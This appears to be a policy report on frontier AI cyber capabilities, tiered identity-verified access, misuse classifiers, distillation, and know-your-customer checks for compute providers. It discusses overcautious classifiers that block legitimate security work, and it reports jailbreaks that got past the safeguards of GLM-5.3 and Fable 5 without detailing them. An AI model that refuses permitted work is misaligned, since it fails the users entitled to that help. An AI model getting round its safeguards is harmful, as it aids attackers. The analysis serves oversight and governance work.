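Estimates of the lag in cyber ability are mostly longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on simulated attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to a closed model from February. *Open-weight models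 trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) gives that estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The estimates come from different tests, so they don't show clearly whether the lag is shrinking.

Adding four to seven months to 7 April puts an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights in late August, near the start of that range. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. In September, it concluded that such models had "now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

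Lee and Barry's estimate points the other way, because six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two views are easier to reconcile if finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It scored 54.4% at building exploits against hardened software, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. By late August, attackers could probably download a model that found flaws about as well as Anthropic's best, but they needed more skill of their own to turn those flaws into attacks.

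| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Why the head start may have outlasted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders gain access | 7 April | 0 | Few people, reportedly no cyber use |
| GPT-5.5 | Late April | About 14 | OpenAI restricts harmful requests |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 | Safeguards limit it in risky areas |
| GLM-5.3 weights | Late August | About 140 | Weaker at building exploits |

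### How much time defenders needed

Anthropic therefore gained about two weeks before the public could use a comparable model, and about 20 weeks before attackers could download something close to one.

Two weeks was enough for some defenders to fix many flaws. Mozilla announced its 271 Firefox fixes on 21 April. A few repairs came before the launch. Willison traced the patch for a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD to 25 March. Mozilla and the OpenBSD project control their own code and can publish updates whenever they choose.

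Open-source projects took much longer. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had then fixed only 75 of the 530 it had reported, so the average leaves out those still unpatched. Most of the flaws it had reported by 22 May still had no known patch in November, more than 23 weeks later. Even by the most generous estimate, staged release gave these projects too little time to patch their flaws.

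A patch also has to reach users. The software industry's convention is to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, so that people can install the update. Infosecurity Magazine, citing Moody's, reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. The patch itself can help attackers in the meantime. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after the fixes were public but before users had received them.

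The head start still helped, because each flaw fixed before August was one fewer for attackers to find with a downloaded model. How much it helped depended on how many flaws people fixed in that time. Open-source projects would have benefited more from extra people to check reports and write patches than from a longer head start.

### Marketing, favouritism and the defenders left out

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called the programme "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. His earlier post, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. If that is right, some of the dangerous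 capability was already publicly available in April, and the restriction gave less protection than Anthropic suggested.

AISI's results are a partial answer, because they come from a government body with nothing to sell and show that Mythos Preview was the first model it had tested to complete the simulated company attack. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention, but thought the caution was justified in this case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing", but within weeks OpenAI was offering its most permissive cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to verified defenders (Help Net Security, *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*).

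Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in its ledger, so outsiders can later check that nobody has changed the record. Outsiders can't judge from the fingerprint whether the finding was important, so Schneier's complaint still applies until the details are public.

Others worry about who got access, because the launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world and gained an advantage over smaller competitors as well as over attackers. The case for choosing them is that one fix to widely used software protects everyone who runs it. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people.

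That reasoning works less well for organisations that have to defend their own networks. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, warned that AI-assisted attacks could hit smaller companies hardest (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview after the June expansion.

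Anthropic responded by offering everyone else a weaker security tool based on its public models. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals and created three levels of access. Only vetted organisations could still use the most capable cyber model, which by November was Claude Mythos 5.2. A US export-control order in June had temporarily cut off even their access to its predecessor, Mythos 5.

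Adding partners makes a leak more likely. Lindner thought the April leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. But Anthropic took eight weeks to announce the larger group, and both the leak and GPT-5.5 came in the first two weeks. By late April little exclusivity was left to protect, which strengthens the case that Anthropic should have admitted more defenders sooner, provided that they could meet its security requirements.

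## How well do identity checks on users work?

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview, which left out most of the people who defend computer networks. Tiered access lets people apply instead, and the developer approves those whose identity it can confirm and whose purpose it accepts. OpenAI began a pilot for security work in February 2026, which it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Anthropic already had a similar programme for weaker models and added its Mythos models to it in October, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

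### From application to monitored account

Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares these programmes with a bank's know-your-customer checks. A bank confirms who a customer is, works out what normal activity looks like for that customer, and examines high-risk customers more closely. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, sets out a similar process:

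1. The applicant proves who they are. Individuals need a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give a legal name, address and registration number.
2. The applicant explains the work. A description is enough for the lowest tier. A firm that does penetration testing, which means breaking into clients' systems with permission to find the weaknesses, needs evidence such as an industry accreditation or credit for a published vulnerability.
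3. The applicant attests that its accounts are secure, because a criminal could otherwise steal the login of someone who had passed. Higher tiers also require background checks on staff.
4. Anthropic approves the applicant for a tier. It aims to decide within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the next. In larger organisations, an administrator then turns on access for particular staff.
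5. Anthropic loosens its misuse classifiers for those users, but only for the kinds of work that the tier covers.
6. Anthropic keeps a record of requests and answers, and people review the ones that its automated systems flag. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

### Why classifiers block harmless requests

Misuse classifiers are AI systems, usually smaller than the models they guard. In security work they often can't separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, because a request to find a flaw reads the same whether the person wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. Anthropic blocks these ambiguous requests, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach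 only the harmless requests in the margin.

A made-up example shows how identity checks can help. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 security requests come from attackers, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of legitimate requests. It will block 99 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones, so about ten in eleven blocks will be mistakes. Suppose vetting then makes attackers ten times rarer among approved users. A looser classifier that catches only 90% of malicious requests would still miss just one malicious request per 100,000 requests, and could block far fewer legitimate users. However, an attacker who passes the vetting gets a more helpful model, so each miss may do more damage.

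### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI's programme had three levels by May 2026: GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the differences with requests about a web software flaw that became public in December 2025.

The user first asks for a working demonstration of the flaw, which a defender might need to check that a fix works. With default safeguards, a classifier flags the chat, or GPT-5.5 declines and offers something safer, such as a script that checks whether a computer runs an affected version. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 builds the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

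The user then asks the model to try the demonstration on a live website by running a harmless command that reports the site's operating system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help check systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a tool to do it and tests the tool on a local server. Nothing in the request shows that the user has permission to test the website, so this level of access depends on OpenAI having vetted the user properly and on the user keeping to authorised work.

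OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and trained it mainly to refuse fewer requests. The middle level still blocks requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

OpenAI now calls the levels Standard, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Its rules at the end of November, which OpenAI sets out in its help pages, were stricter for newer models:

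| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
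| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At launch, OpenAI limited all users to defensive tasks.

### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

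Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but only vetted users can get Claude Mythos, which has looser ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that it sent requests flagged by its classifiers to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and notified the user. Fable 5.1, released in September, can search for software vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests still go to an Opus model.

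Security professionals can apply for three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and exploit development. It is open only to organisations, for up to 75 people each.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people per organisation. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier, according to Anthropic.

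No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or physical damage. Approval covers only one field, so an approved penetration tester still faces the biology safeguards. Life scientists apply through a separate programme that Anthropic developed with the US government.

OpenAI and Anthropic have partly swapped places on how widely they offer access to cyber tools. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's broad programme with Anthropic's, which then covered only about 40 organisations. By December, independent researchers could apply to Anthropic to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, while OpenAI accepted individual applications only for Daybreak Blue, which doesn't loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

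### Evidence on misuse

Neither company's programme guide gives the number of approved accounts banned or the share of approved users who misused their access, so outsiders can't calculate how often vetting fails. The best-known failure is the April leak of Mythos Preview. Limiting the number of users per organisation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since any approved user can lose a password or deliberately misuse the model.

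There is more evidence about how well classifiers stop unvetted users. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Days after the release, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

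These results are encouraging, but Anthropic ran or reported most of the tests itself, and it had a commercial reason to release the model. A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone.

### Distillation through false accounts

Identity checks on security professionals are less effective against distillation, because a company that wants to copy a model's abilities can use ordinary accounts. It may ask only for answers to coding or reasoning problems, and each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that distillers often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts.

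On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

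If distillation is the main reason for the narrowing gap, better checks on accounts could lengthen the head start that a restricted release gives defenders. If distillation is only a minor reason, Chinese developers would catch up at nearly the same pace without it, and better checks would add little to that head start.

Anthropic's main defences against distillation don't depend on checking users' identities. A classifier looks for signs of distillation and sends suspicious requests to a weaker model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped giving new API accounts a feature that distillers had used to extract the model's reasoning. Checking every customer's identity would make fake accounts more expensive, but it would also require millions of ordinary users to show identity documents.

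### Wrongful refusals

Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom probably never ask about security or biology, so the rate for security professionals is likely much higher. Anthropic acknowledges that its public models block most cybersecurity work.

The safeguards have since become less intrusive. By September, Anthropic's biology classifiers were flagging 85% fewer harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology than at Fable 5's launch. Users of its coding tool could also expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifiers became.

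Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model, so comparing them gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance for users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In November, the two 5.2 versions were less than one point apart on a test of scientific research tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The reduction therefore varies a lot with the kind of work.

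Verification can solve the problem quickly for some people. Claude blocked one security researcher in the morning, and Anthropic approved the researcher's application three hours later, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. In early December, however, Anthropic said that high demand was delaying its reviews for Red Team Access and warned that approved users might still run into blocks on permitted work. Delays matter most in an emergency such as the Hugging Face breach.

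### Privacy and customers who want no records

Applicants must trust a third party with sensitive information. Persona, an identity-checking company, holds their ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, such as to review an appeal, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the selfie is converted into a template of the person's facial geometry. The chat platform Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and reversed the decision after users objected. Claude users have also objected, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

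Some businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. These agreements conflict with monitoring, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In April, Anthropic's application form for security professionals, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with such agreements. In June, the company began requiring 30 days of storage for all use of Fable and Mythos. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned customers that safety monitoring had moved closer to potential government access.

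In September, Anthropic announced a proposed compromise that would keep the records on cloud systems the customer controls. Automated monitoring would still run, but by default the customer's staff would do any human review. This should satisfy a bank that worries about leaks. It would work less well if the customer were misusing the model, because its staff would be reviewing the evidence against it. The system was not yet generally available in early December. In the meantime, some customers could use Mythos with no retention, so the 30-day rule already had exceptions.

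OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention. An organisation that has zero data retention must set up an additional safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber.

### Who gets left out

Established organisations can more easily supply the evidence used to verify applicants. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and proof of recent work to get Red Team Access. AppSec Santa's early impression was that Anthropic approved people with public work tied to a named organisation, and a talented newcomer may have neither. In biology, OpenAI limits special access to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

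Foreign applicants face further obstacles. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it was available only to a set of US organisations. An October version of Anthropic's guide says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These security concerns are reasonable, but they can exclude honest defenders because of where they live. Nationality is also hard to check quickly, and in June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time.

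Private companies decide who may use some of the best defensive tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it keeps sole discretion to withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected security firm may have to compete with firms that have a much better model.

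### Users that the checks cannot reach

Identity checks work only when people have to reach the model through the developer's service. The developer's own staff don't apply for access as customers do. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without an account and without the developer's classifiers or logs.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in identity checks. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon researchers' findings, it found that Kimi K2.7, from the open-weight developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic took this as evidence that the jailbreak had exposed nothing uniquely dangerous. It also means that blocking those requests on Fable gave little protection against anyone willing to use another model. Customer checks are most useful for abilities that no open-weight model yet has. Once a large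 open-weight model has them, the company that rents out the computers to run it may be the only one still able to ask who is using it.

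## Could computing providers screen who trains large models?

Companies that rent out chips could check their customers much as OpenAI and Anthropic check security professionals, but they could do it earlier, while a model is still being trained.

Compute is a practical place to check because large amounts are hard to hide and easy to measure. People can easily copy data and algorithms but not chips, and providers already track each customer's hours for billing. Renting also leaves the provider with more control than selling, because a provider can cut off a customer at any moment, while nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

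### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on their largest customers. The scheme would cover any organisation, American or foreign, whose compute use passes a threshold measured in total operations. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train then-leading models such as GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models had used that much compute by 2023. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry.

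The provider would record the customer's legal name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or substantially controls it, and check these details against government registries. The customer would explain in general terms how it planned to use the compute. The provider would watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would only run a finished model but appears to be training one.

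Providers would keep this information in their own files for most customers, and report a customer to the government only if it matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs include inclusion on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than the leading models had needed, which would alert officials to an unusually ambitious training run. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme, and officials could order a provider to stop serving a customer that broke the rules.

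A customer's total computing use builds up over time, so Egan and Heim suggest alerts at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would end access for any customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks.

### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that providers could play, and know-your-customer (KYC) checks are only one part of these.

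| Role | What the provider does | How feasible it was in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the data centre, its network and the models inside | Good enough against opportunists, but not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeper | Keeps records of customers and the compute they use | Highly feasible, and already common |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether their usage matches what they declared | Likely feasible for identity and for the type and size of a job |
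| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off compute | Easy for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

A provider can do much of this screening without reading a customer's code or data. Its billing records show which chips the customer rented and for how long, and are hard for customers to falsify. Providers also measure power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep the equipment running, and some measure how busy each chip is. A large training run is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular ways, with little traffic to the internet.

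Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished between AI jobs using ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. However, researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than those in a commercial data centre. A 5% error rate may also be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

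Providers can currently learn that a customer is training a very large model, but not whether it is dangerous. They cannot see what data the model is learning from, or whether its developer has tested it for dangerous abilities. Some newer chips have secure areas that could let a customer prove one such fact without revealing anything else, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated this technique in commercial use.

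### How large the orders are

Such a customer is easy to notice, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and a training run might achieve 40% of that.

- Each chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.
- The run therefore needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹), or about 2.9 million chip-days.
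- To finish in 90 days, the customer needs about 32,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues estimate that the same run would take around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation, but those assumptions imply about 38,000.

At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the 90-day run would cost about $140 million. The customer would have to negotiate an order that large with the provider's sales staff, usually well in advance because chips are scarce, and would want all the chips in one place with fast connections between them. Egan and Heim expect most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it, so few would need close attention. If the provider overlooked the order, the run would still trigger the 50% alert after 45 days and the 80% alert after 72.

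Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the same run would need about 14,000 of them. The table applies this calculation to the thresholds and run sizes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The paper's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates by Epoch AI.

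| Training run or legal threshold | Operations | H100s for 90 days | B200s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 470 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,800 | 3,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12,200 | 5,400 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 21,200 | 9,400 |
| California SB 53 threshold | 10²⁶ | 32,200 | 14,300 |

On this estimate, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, used about a third less computation than California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A provider that screened customers only at that threshold might have missed one of the most capable models of its time, while one that used the EU's lower threshold would have checked OpenAI long before training finished.

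A customer's total compute use is also only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. Developers run many experiments, and Egan and Heim note that a project may use two to four times as much compute as its final training run. A customer that passes 10²⁶ operations may have trained several smaller models and no frontier model, so the provider would have to ask what the customer trained.

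### What a training threshold misses

A customer could split a training run between several providers so that each sees only a part below the threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that providers would struggle to detect this unless they shared information. Splitting a run used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly, but newer methods need much less communication. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, although it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training runs.

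Mueller, a sceptic whom that paper cites, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. This is a good argument against tracking every chip, but a weaker one against screening the largest orders, because most developers still prefer to keep their chips together. However, the paper warns that large runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

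Providers could respond by comparing customer lists. US competition law may restrict rivals from sharing such information, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what it allows. They also point to a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify their shared customers without revealing the others. Heim and colleagues add that a provider should record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. A customer that rents enough chips for a frontier run will then stand out even if it switches to another provider halfway through.

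More efficient training is a harder problem, because it doesn't require anyone to cheat. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, took less than a sixth of the compute of GPT-4 and did better on most common tests. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models. The government could lower the threshold, but then providers would have to check many more customers, most of them harmless. Some dangerous models have never needed much compute. Egan and Heim acknowledge that specialised models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons in 2023, and they leave those models to other safeguards.

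A threshold for training also has little to do with how people use finished models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need to train one. If a criminal group ran such a model on 100 H100s for a month, it would use at most about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of California's threshold. Checking everyone who used that much would cover many ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim's proposal leaves out compute for running models, although they think governments might oversee it later.

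### The US rules from 2024 to 2026

The US government came close to requiring some of these checks. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify and record who their customers were, to counter hacking. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 then called for reports on foreign customers who trained frontier models. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule under which American providers and their foreign resellers would verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those that did large training runs. Providers would not have had to check American customers, because the 2023 order relied on developers to report their own runs.

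Checking every foreign customer was controversial. In 2023, a government advisory committee on telecommunications warned that it would do little against cyber threats, raise privacy problems and make American providers less competitive. Commerce had not finalised the rule when the 2023 order ended in January 2025. The end of that order removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order survived, but there is no sign that Commerce has finalised the identity checks since.

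By 2026, lawmakers were more concerned about China than about frontier models in general. Export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but these companies could rent the same chips abroad. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover providing computing power over the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

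Commerce then acted without waiting for a new law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers these companies' subsidiaries, so exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips to run their recommendation systems.

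The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in export controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 750 H100s, which could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. The rule adds up the compute across linked data centres, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting work among them. Commerce is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the details.

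The November rule shows that the US government is willing to make companies screen customers for compute, at a far lower threshold than in any law on AI safety. But the rule addresses a different risk, because whether a licence is needed depends on where the customer's parent company is headquartered. An American start-up could rent 40 times as many chips without anyone having to ask what it was training.

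### What providers do voluntarily

The best evidence on what providers do comes from Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024 and studied the privacy policies of others. Providers already collected names, payment details, login locations and, in some cases, government identity documents. They used this information to send bills, sell services, maintain equipment, and detect fraud and abuse. They could close the accounts of customers who broke their terms of service, and often did. But no US law required them to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips, and their routine checks were not designed to judge whether a customer should be training a frontier model.

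Microsoft, one of the largest providers, publicly called in 2023 for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on advanced AI as part of a regulatory system, which would also bind its competitors. A provider that adopted strict checks on its own could lose customers to one with looser checks.

To license certain chip exports to China, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) required, among other conditions, that the recipient run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

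### The record of KYC in banking

Banks have the longest experience with KYC, and it has been expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. The US Treasury's enforcement agency had a budget of $229 million for 2024. Checks on compute should cost far less, because a few large providers would examine a small number of customers, each spending tens of millions of dollars or more. Providers could therefore afford to investigate each one thoroughly.

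Egan and Heim don't estimate how much money laundering the banks' checks detect, so it isn't possible to weigh the cost of the checks against their results. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce the requirement and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. This is discouraging for a voluntary scheme, since many banks ignored even a legal duty until regulators enforced it.

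Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers split larger sums across several days or accounts. Bankers call this "structuring", and it closely resembles splitting a training run between providers. The United States made structuring a crime, which deters some people but doesn't help a bank detect it when the bank sees only one of the accounts.

Other customers hid behind shell companies. In January 2024, the US began requiring companies to disclose their owners, and Egan and Heim hoped this would also make it harder for buyers of compute to hide this way. The Treasury exempted domestic companies in 2025, so providers have one less way to find out who really owns an American customer.

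Compute providers have one advantage over banks in screening customers, because very few customers want 30,000 chips for three months, while a money launderer can hide among millions of similar transactions. Screening should therefore work better against a newcomer in a hurry than against a patient, well-funded organisation with a convincing front company.

### Developers that control their own compute

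The companies most likely to train the next frontier model often have no independent provider to check them. Google and Meta run their own data centres. Others rent from companies with a stake in their success. In 2024, OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit when the developer progresses quickly. Even an honest provider would learn little from an identity check on a partner it already knows well.

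Egan and Heim would like to include compute that companies use internally, but expect the government would need new legal authority to do so. While it was in force, the 2023 executive order instead required owners to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That threshold is about 100,000 H100s at full speed, three times as many as the 90-day run in the example needs.

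Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, eventually, rules to keep providers independent enough of the developers they serve. Most of these measures would require legislation. Without it, customer screening would mainly affect smaller developers and newcomers, while the largest companies would decide for themselves whether to go ahead with a training run.

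## How does a company safety framework work?

Many of the largest developers have written their own rules for training and releasing models, in their safety frameworks.

Most frameworks rely on an "if-then" rule. The company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and tests its models. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or, in some cases, before it continues training.

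The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model in two situations. In the first, the model was far enough below the thresholds that ordinary safeguards were adequate. In the second, the model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic had added the stronger safeguards and tested again to confirm that the model needed nothing more.

An if-then rule lets people agree on safeguards even if they disagree about the danger. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help build a biological weapon gives up little by promising strict safeguards in case one does. The company also makes the promise before it has a finished model it wants to sell.

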